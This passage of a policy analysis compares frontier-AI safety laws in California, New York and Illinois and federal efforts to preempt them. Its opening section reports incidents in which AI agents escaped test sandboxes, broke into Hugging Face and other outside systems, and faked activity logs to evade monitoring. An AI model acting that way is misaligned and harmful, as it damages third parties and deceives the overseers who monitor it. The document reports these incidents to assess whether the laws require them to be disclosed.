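It is less clear whether the deception category applies. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, though KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Faking activity logs looks much like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring, and a model that can organize hundreds of copies of itself for an attack arguably shows a higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to pass a test and were far from causing mass casualties.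 METR and Redwood Research also published their findings about the logs after Snow testified. On the evidence now public, OpenAI should at least have had to explain why it thought the category did not apply.

Other cases soon followed.

| Incident | What is publicly known | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | Agents left the sandbox, broke in and faked logs | The state says no; the deception category makes it arguable |
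| Another unreleased OpenAI model | It left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub | Probably not, without injury or proof of deception |
| OpenAI agents and a German website, May 2026 | They hijacked the site | Not according to Mission Local |
| Anthropic's Claude models | They entered outside systems during four cybersecurity tests | No, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no concealment |
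| Meta's model | It entered another company's systems | Not according to Mission Local |

The Anthropic cases, which the company examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), began with a setup mistake. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the real internet. The models discounted signs that their targets were real and carried on. SB 53 has no category for this alarming failure.

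In each case the public learned of the incident because a company or a journalist chose to reveal it. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but no law required it to tell the public. Since reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether any developer has filed one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

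A spokesperson for the office defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Excluding a stolen laptop or a phishing email is reasonable, but a developer losing control of its most capable model, which then attacks another company, is close to what the law's supporters feared most. A report would have taken OpenAI a few hours, so the injury requirement saved developers almost no work, and it kept the most informative events of the year from being reported.

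Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He could bring a case even without a reportable incident, because OpenAI could also be liable if it broke its own framework or misled the public about following it. What the company knew, and when, would be very important. It had noticed irregular activity in May but limited the outside investigators to 18 days in June and July, and they agreed not to examine its safeguards or response.

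### California reconsiders

Newsom responded on September 18, 2026, with an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess the risks of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

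The order also produced recommendations, which the governor's office announced on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing from training onward and widen the list of reportable incidents. Developers would need verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, which goes further than SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

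These are proposals for the legislature, and SB 53's duties have not changed so far. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and it might have. Its yearly audits would have begun in 2026, but an auditor reviewing OpenAI's safety protocol would not necessarily have found an unknown flaw in a package service.

### Disclosure without a minimum standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that SB 53 makes companies keep their safety commitments but doesn't require those commitments to be adequate. A developer could legally publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing", the group argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025). The law doesn't require a company to reduce a serious risk it finds in a model it has already released. Because nobody routinely checks compliance, the attorney general has to rely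 on press reports, tips and suspicion. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

Suppose two large developers each discover that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. One has promised in its framework not to release such a model until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards. The other has promised only that senior management will consider the matter. If both release the model without safeguards, only the first has violated its framework and therefore broken the law.

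Companies may already be responding to this incentive. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels. SB 53 did not prevent these changes, though competition could explain them just as well as the law.

The best defense of SB 53 is that in 2025 nobody knew enough to write a good standard. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a way to collect evidence so that later rules don't lock in a mistake or arrive too late. Published frameworks let researchers compare companies, and if a framework is weak, people can at least see that. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so a person harmed by a model could still sue for negligence and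 cite the framework as evidence of how little the developer did.

That defense makes sense, but it depends on the evidence reaching the government. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California must ensure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. The published documents have been useful by that test, since the Midas Project could not have made its complaint without them, but the incident system failed in its first summer. ARI's criticism is largely right about safety in the short run. Wider incident reporting would be the easiest fix, because it doesn't require agreement about what a safe model is.

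### Whether large developers shape the rules to suit themselves

Critics also complain that big developers support rules they already meet because the rules burden everyone else. Anthropic backed SB 53 and already had most of the required documents. In December 2025, it said the law gave developers flexibility and spared smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens". OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, then called for a stronger version on August 21, 2026, a month after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

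People also move between the companies and the groups that advise on the rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group and contributed to the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is now at OpenAI. The report discloses both moves. Neither proves that anyone changed a recommendation to favor a company, but readers should know about them.

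The theory that the law is a barrier to smaller rivals does not fit SB 53 well. A startup that trains a frontier model has to publish seven facts about it and report disasters, and it faces no fine. Anthropic's own proposal would have covered companies with $100 million in revenue, so the law's $500 million threshold was a poor result if Anthropic wanted to burden smaller rivals. Several industry groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, fought the bill to the end, which is strange if it favored large firms.

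There is better evidence that industry pressure weakened the rules. Opponents' objections led legislators to remove the audits, cut the penalty and narrow the incident categories, and all three changes benefited large developers.

The barrier theory could become more convincing if California adopts the stricter plan. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Newsom's office has proposed baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that could require a ten-person startup to undergo the same testing and verification as OpenAI. Such a startup would have a much stronger case against the plan than anyone has had against SB 53.

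## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: faster reporting and outside audits

In the first year of California's SB 53, the law did not require developers to report some very alarming incidents, and nobody routinely checked whether they kept their published promises. New York and Illinois have since copied most of SB 53 into their own laws. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 sets the same 72-hour deadline and also requires large developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028. Neither law adds to California's list of reportable incidents, though New York's legislature originally voted for a much broader one. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

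### How the RAISE Act lost its strictest parts

Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The June text was closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to its SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the June text and replaces it with one modeled on SB 53. Hochul signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026. The stricter June text was due to take effect 90 days after the first signing, so it seems to have been formally in force for about a week.

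The table compares an early New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act, the version that passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and the rewrite.

| Subject | Draft, spring 2025 | Passed in June 2025 | Rewritten in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | No | No |
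| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Events that show an increased risk | The same, plus actual disasters | Mostly events that injure someone |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |

In May 2025, a group of organizations argued in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* that the RAISE Act's yearly audits would be a barrier to entry and would burden "upstart" developers most. The point about upstarts was weak, since the draft covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. The group also warned that developers might need approval before releasing a model, which the draft did not require. Legislators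 removed both the audit and the whistleblower protections before the June vote, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, which mentions concerns about the audit's cost and effectiveness. The audit requirement was therefore already gone when Governor Hochul rewrote the bill.

It did remove the June text's release ban, which barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. If a person misused the model, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable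 result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. These conditions gave developers more protection than SB 1047 had.

In her signing memo, Hochul complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of the ban, because the text never defined an unreasonable risk and developers would have had to wait for a court to do so. The rewrite deleted the ban rather than clarifying it. It also deleted the duties to put appropriate safeguards in place and to keep test records that would let others repeat the tests. Under the final act, a large developer may release a model it knows is dangerous, as long as its own framework allows this and it is honest about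 the risk.

The move from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold helps well-funded laboratories that have no product. Under the June text, a company like Safe Superintelligence would have been subject to every duty after training a frontier model and spending $100 million on compute. Now it would have only the light duties of a smaller developer, as in California.

The rewrite also dropped a clause on distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one that is nearly as capable. The June text treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its training compute cost more than $5 million, even if the training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The clause would have covered capable models that compute thresholds miss, but only for companies that had already spent $100 million.

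### A shorter deadline for fewer incidents

After the events of summer 2026, the narrower list of incidents looks like the most damaging change. The June text required a report when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, when its weights were stolen or escaped, when important controls failed, or when someone used the model without authorization. The event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt.

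The attack on Hugging Face would very likely have met that test. OpenAI's testers had asked the models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, and the sandbox meant to contain them failed. The final act instead uses California's four categories almost word for word. If New York's officials interpret them as California's did, a developer in the same position will not have to report the attack, and the 72-hour deadline will not apply.

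The June definition also had a weakness, because AI agents often do small things that nobody requested, and developers would have had to guess which of these showed an increased risk. Some might have overwhelmed the state with trivial reports while others reported almost nothing. Official guidance with examples could have fixed most of this problem.

For incidents that do qualify, the shorter deadline is reasonable. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, on a sensible reading whichever comes first, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal determination. Amodei had called the same deadline in SB 1047 too short, but New York requires little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description. The developer can also amend its report later.

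### What New York's new office can do

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, administers the act. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts with the office every two years, and they may not operate a frontier model in the state without one. This resembles a license, but the act does not let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

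The office's power to write rules matters more. It can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act and consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring more information after an incident. It might use this power to ask about escapes that injured nobody. Asking for this information in a separate report would be safer than redefining a critical safety incident, because a developer could argue in court that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition.

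The act doesn't clearly let the office decide how safe a model must be. In May 2026, Gounardes introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows the bill in committee. The bill would bring back part of the deleted ban in a form that answers Hochul's complaint, because developers could read the standard in advance instead of waiting for a court to define it.

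Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that practical and constitutional limits may keep a New York financial regulator from supervising Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal Commerce Department could. The practical limit is probably hiring. The act lets the New York regulator charge large developers for its costs, so it can at least afford some specialists.

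### Campaign spending over the act

Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to remove the release ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, which gave the bill's opponents much of what they wanted. Supporters still described the signing as a defeat for the technology industry. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that had backed the bill, celebrated its passage "past big-money opposition from Big Tech super PACs" (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums).

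Leading the Future, the industry-backed campaign network, then spent against Bores when he ran for Congress in 2026. Public First, which Anthropic funds, was on the other side of the wider campaign over AI rules. Spending against one legislator can also discourage others from proposing similar laws. If that was the aim, the spending had no visible effect in Illinois. The House there passed a bill with an audit requirement by 110 to 0 in May 2026, after the Senate had approved it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

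### How the Illinois audit works

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Most of the Illinois law follows California's, including the definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a critical safety incident. Incident reports and whistleblower protections start in January 2027. The framework and audit requirements start a year later, but the delay in requiring developers to publish a framework hardly matters because California already requires one.

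The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have shown that it can do the job, which includes having employed or hired experts in frontier model safety. The developer must give it access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying.

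The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk summaries and honest statements. The auditor must describe any material deviation, record the explanation and recommend improvements. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe.

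A weak framework therefore makes an audit easier to pass. Bullock calls the framework of Elon Musk's company xAI "barebones" but good enough to comply with California's law. An auditor would have few promises to check xAI against, whereas a company that made twenty detailed promises could fail on any of them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. New York's abandoned draft would have let officials see everything except what federal law required the developer to withhold. Illinois legislators may have expected officials to obtain some full reports anyway, since the act exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests.

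The company does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. If the audit shows that the company broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. If the auditor finds only that the controls are poor, the main consequence is damage to the company's reputation.

Suppose a developer's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, but the developer stops after two because a rival is about to launch. If each month of delay loses it $25 million in revenue, as in the earlier example, skipping those two weeks saves it about $12 million. A $1 million fine would not change its decision, but New York's original penalties of $10 million and then $30 million might have. The developer could also rewrite its framework to promise "adequate" testing, publish a justification and pass the next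 audit.

Even so, the audit makes it much more likely that someone will find out when a large developer violates its framework. Such a violation also breaks the law in California, and will in New York from 2027, but neither state requires an outside audit. Their attorneys general could use a published Illinois audit to start their own cases.

### Whether paid auditors will be strict

Bullock expects the Illinois system to produce a race to the bottom among auditors. A developer can replace its auditor every year, so an auditor that asks hard questions risks losing the contract to a more lenient one. He argues that only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after something went wrong would discourage companies from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor.

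The rule against fees that depend on the result does not remove this incentive, because an auditor with a fixed fee this year still wants to be hired next year. The incentive is stronger because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, a much larger share than a large accounting firm would usually lose with one client.

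American public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board to inspect and discipline those auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois's SB 315 does not set up a system for licensing or overseeing auditors, and that its penalties apply only to developers. California's SB 1047 would at least have let the state fine auditors.

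The law does make lenient audits somewhat risky. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed. If an auditor approved a company that was later found to have ignored its framework, everyone could see who had signed. The attorney general could also argue that a sham audit is not the independent audit the law requires, and seek a penalty from the developer. Neither deterrent is very strong, because redactions may hide the details that would expose a careless audit, and an auditor may never be caught if nothing goes wrong.

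Bullock calls the audit provisions "well designed" and blames the state's limited capacity instead. SB 315 does not explicitly let any agency write rules, so it is unclear whether anyone in Illinois can set minimum standards for an audit or bar an auditor that does bad work. He would rather have the federal government license auditors. It would be simpler for the state to choose the auditor and bill the developer, which would remove most of the auditor's incentive to please the developer. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the act, so it would not need a new way to collect the money. It would still need staff who can tell a good auditor from a bad one, but that is much easier than auditing a frontier model.

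### Whether anyone is qualified

John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, raised the problem of auditors' skills while the bill was still in committee. He said on May 13 that he saw nothing to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments the following week specified who could do the audits and what the audits should include. Curran became a chief co-sponsor of the bill on May 27.

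TechNet, a technology industry group, objected. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a familiar phrase in accounting, but frontier AI safety has no equivalent standards.

Her objection would be stronger if auditors had to decide whether a model is safe. Checking whether a company completed the four weeks of testing it promised takes access and persistence more than rare expertise. An auditor needs deeper technical knowledge when a promise is vague, such as a commitment to "robust" safeguards. Because the Illinois audit is narrow, the people available can carry it out, but an honest and competent auditor can also approve a company whose plan is inadequate.

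Access to company material may be as scarce as auditing skill. OpenAI restricted the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but an auditor under Illinois's SB 315 would have a legal right to all the material it reasonably needs, which is considerably better than relying on the company's goodwill.

The 2028 start date also gives auditors time to prepare. California's new registry of AI auditors and its system of independent verification organizations may help the field grow. A firm that does this work in California could use the same staff in Illinois.

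### How far the three state laws conflict

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
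| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing on ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Broad power to write rules | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

No requirement in the table prevents a company from obeying the others. A developer that reports within 72 hours, hires an auditor and files the New York and Illinois forms can comply with all three laws using one framework and one transparency report per model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws "substantially harmonized" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

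The wording differs in places. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the New York and California frameworks as identical, which is nearly right. A company can satisfy all three laws by writing the more detailed description.

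Having three laws duplicates paperwork and penalties. Breaking a single promise in a framework could violate all three, with combined penalties of up to $3 million the first time and $7 million after that. The total could be higher if courts count a long breach as several violations. Three attorneys general could also interpret the same vague sentence in a framework differently. These burdens are real but small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

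The laws could still become less alike. New York's office may add its own reporting requirements, and Newsom's office wants California to adopt minimum safety standards and a shutdown power. Even a federal reporting system might not make the states' requirements uniform. California and New York can accept federal incident reports in place of their own if the federal rules are strict enough, but Illinois will accept a federal system only if it also requires independent audits.

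Any state that goes further could affect products far beyond its borders. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Capitol News Illinois reported (Dougherty, 2026). Developers are unlikely to give up that many customers to avoid an audit, though they might delay a release in a state that required approval beforehand.

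## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois can set rules for the whole AI industry only as long as Congress and the courts let them. Since May 2025, President Trump and Republicans in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. The three states' frontier AI laws have survived every attempt, partly because the administration has directed its lawsuits at other targets and partly because Congress has not agreed on what should replace the laws.

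### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025), the moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing a wide range of laws on AI models and automated decisions, including rules meant to reduce bias or promote transparency. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws that a moratorium would have blocked, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving cars. The House version would almost certainly have kept California from enforcing SB 53 until 2035, and it offered no federal safety rules in exchange.

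Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore pushed a version that made the ban a condition of broadband grants. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House* (2025) reported that the final version offered states a share of $500 million in extra funding if they stopped enforcing their AI laws for five years. That averages $10 million per state, so California could have refused the money and kept its laws. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had objected that a June draft held the broadband program's full $42 billion "hostage".

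Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year pause that exempted some state laws. She then abandoned the deal, arguing that Congress could not block state protections before it passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* identifies Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted to keep it.

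Cruz voted to remove his own provision after the deal collapsed, so this vote doesn't prove that the Senate opposes preemption, though people often cite it as proof. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that criticized the moratorium, attributed the defeat to how its sponsors had drafted it to fit the budget rules, and did not think that nearly every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. Later that year, Trump wanted preemption in the annual defense bill. Several House Republicans called it federal overreach, and Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to the magazine Reason (2025).

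### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, as published in the Federal Register, mostly assigns tasks to federal agencies, many due within 90 days. Jung (2026) found in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

| Who | Assignment | Position in June 2026 |
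|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court | Created on January 9 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | More than three months late |
| Commerce Department | Deny states with such laws some of their broadband money | More than three months late |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | Waiting for Commerce's list |
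| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that alter truthful AI outputs | More than three months late |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law | Framework published on March 20 |

Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states unless the states promised not to enforce the laws in question while receiving the money.

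The order exempts some state laws, but only from the federal legislation it calls for. Trump told his advisers that this legislation should not override lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The Justice Department could therefore still sue over a child-safety law.

### What an executive order can do to a state law

A president cannot cancel a state law, so each assignment in the order depends on a court's power or a power Congress has already given an agency.

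In a lawsuit, the government has to convince a judge that the state law is invalid. The order suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt it. That would be difficult with a law on frontier models, because there is hardly any federal regulation for it to conflict with. Trump revoked the closest thing to such a regulation, Biden's reporting rule, in January 2025.

The order also suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law that bars the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Showing that SB 53 affects developers outside California would therefore not be enough. Courts usually weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and SB 53's compliance costs look small next to the catastrophes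 it is meant to prevent.

A free-speech challenge seems more promising. The order directs Commerce to look for laws that violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures, and SB 53 requires companies to publish their own assessments of controversial risks. California would answer that the law requires facts about a commercial product, as many safety laws do. It is unclear which view a court would accept.

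The funding threat has limits too, since agencies can attach only the conditions that Congress allows. The FCC would need statutory authority over AI models, and an FTC policy statement would be only the agency's reading of existing law, which judges could reject. Congress could override hundreds of state laws with one sentence, while lawsuits, as Jung points out, can challenge only one law at a time. Trump implicitly accepts this in his order, which calls for a national standard made "with the Congress".

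Even so, the administration can discourage legislators without winning in court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told NPR in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that he received a White House memo describing his AI bill as "unfixable" without explanation. A White House official replied that the White House had never told a state it could not enact protections for children.

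### What the litigation task force has done

The main case concerned a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump's order names. The law required developers and business users of AI to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and college admissions. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. The department argued in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes, and because it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

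Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. State legislators then replaced the law with a narrower one. Jung counts this as the task force's first win. It was a practical victory, but because the state had already agreed to a pause, the court's order is weak evidence that the law was unconstitutional. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* adds that the department's announcement did not mention the task force and that its complaint did not raise the law's effects on other states. The case therefore did not test the argument that would matter most for other state AI laws. In July, the administration issued another proposal against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

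In August, the Justice Department again supported xAI, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

*US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October memo that merges the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which will also prosecute fraud and other crimes committed with AI. Trump had ordered agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence". On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI, though the guidance has little to do with state laws.

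Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, so lawsuits may still come. But the equal-protection argument used in Colorado doesn't fit a law about catastrophic risk, and the government may struggle to find a company willing to sue. Anthropic backed SB 53, and OpenAI now wants California to strengthen it. The department could sue alone, but Jung expects that would be harder than joining a private company's case.

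### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House (2026) published its recommendations for a federal law. Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and states could not regulate AI development. They also could not penalize a developer for a crime that someone else committed with its model. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

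SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all regulate development, so all three would probably be overridden. The framework would not replace them with comparable duties. It recommends only that national security agencies understand what frontier models can do and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. It also recommends against creating any new federal body to write AI rules.

The rule on other people's crimes would have applied to the earlier example of a stranger who removes an open-weight model's refusals and attacks a power grid. California could prosecute the stranger but could not penalize the company under an AI law, however careless its testing. The law firm Proskauer notes that general state laws would remain in force, so it is unclear whether the rule would allow a negligence suit or treat it as a forbidden penalty.

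"Undue burden" is also unclear. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the phrase comes from the constitutional test courts use for burdens on interstate commerce, but the White House applies it to burdens on AI development and use. A state law could therefore pass that test and still be preempted because it slows the adoption of AI. Companies would lack legal certainty until courts decide how much a state law may slow adoption.

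The framework also seems to give states less room on child safety than the December order promised. The order spared child-safety laws written specifically for AI, while the only laws the framework clearly protects are general ones, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. The administration wanted Congress to pass it by the end of 2026, but Congress had not done so as of early December.

### Whether the country needs a single rule

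Trump argues in his order that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". This is a serious problem for AI law in general. A small company that sells hiring software might need to test for bias one way for Colorado and another for Illinois, and pay a lawyer to follow every change. But the argument is weak against the frontier laws, which barely affect startups. Even if all fifty states passed versions of SB 53, and each added $200,000 a year in legal advice and filings, a large developer would pay $10 million a year, or 1% of the costs of a company that spends $1 billion.

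States could also define the same term differently. If one state counted any theft of model weights as a critical safety incident and another counted only thefts that led to injury, a developer would need two procedures or would have to follow the stricter definition everywhere. Such differences are a nuisance, but they become a serious obstacle only when one state requires something that another forbids, and the three frontier laws contain no such conflict.

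The best argument for a national rule, which rests on democracy and expertise, is a reason for Congress to regulate catastrophic risk well, but it does not justify stopping the states while nobody else regulates that risk. California has roughly 12% of the American population, yet its legislature wrote most of the definitions that now govern frontier developers everywhere, and a voter in Texas has no say in them. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and federal officials know far more than a state emergency office about foreign spies or biological weapons.

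Supporters of preemption also point to competition with China. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* connects a single standard to what it calls the "AI Cold War". None of the three frontier laws makes a developer wait for approval, so it is hard to see how they could make the United States lose its lead. The argument would be stronger if a large state began to delay model releases.

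Defenders of the states, such as Knapp, reply that the frontier laws are nearly alike. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This similarity is a good answer to the complaint about a patchwork of laws, but it also makes a federal law easier to write, because Congress could copy what the states agree on.

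Many state officials would welcome a federal law. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in September 2026 to create a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Fiefia said of Congress that "they not only will not act, they can't act," which is why states act in the meantime.

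If Congress overrides state AI laws without replacing them, developers would still be liable for negligence but would have no duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident. The country would also lose the chance to learn from the states' different approaches, for example whether Illinois's audits find problems. This seems to be the decisive objection to the 2025 moratorium, and it also applies to the White House framework, but not to a federal law that sets adequate duties of its own.

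### Dean Ball's proposed bargain

Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote a model statute that would pause certain state rules for three years in exchange for federal transparency duties on developers. On Hyperdimensional, he describes those duties as about "as modest a cost" as developers could hope for.

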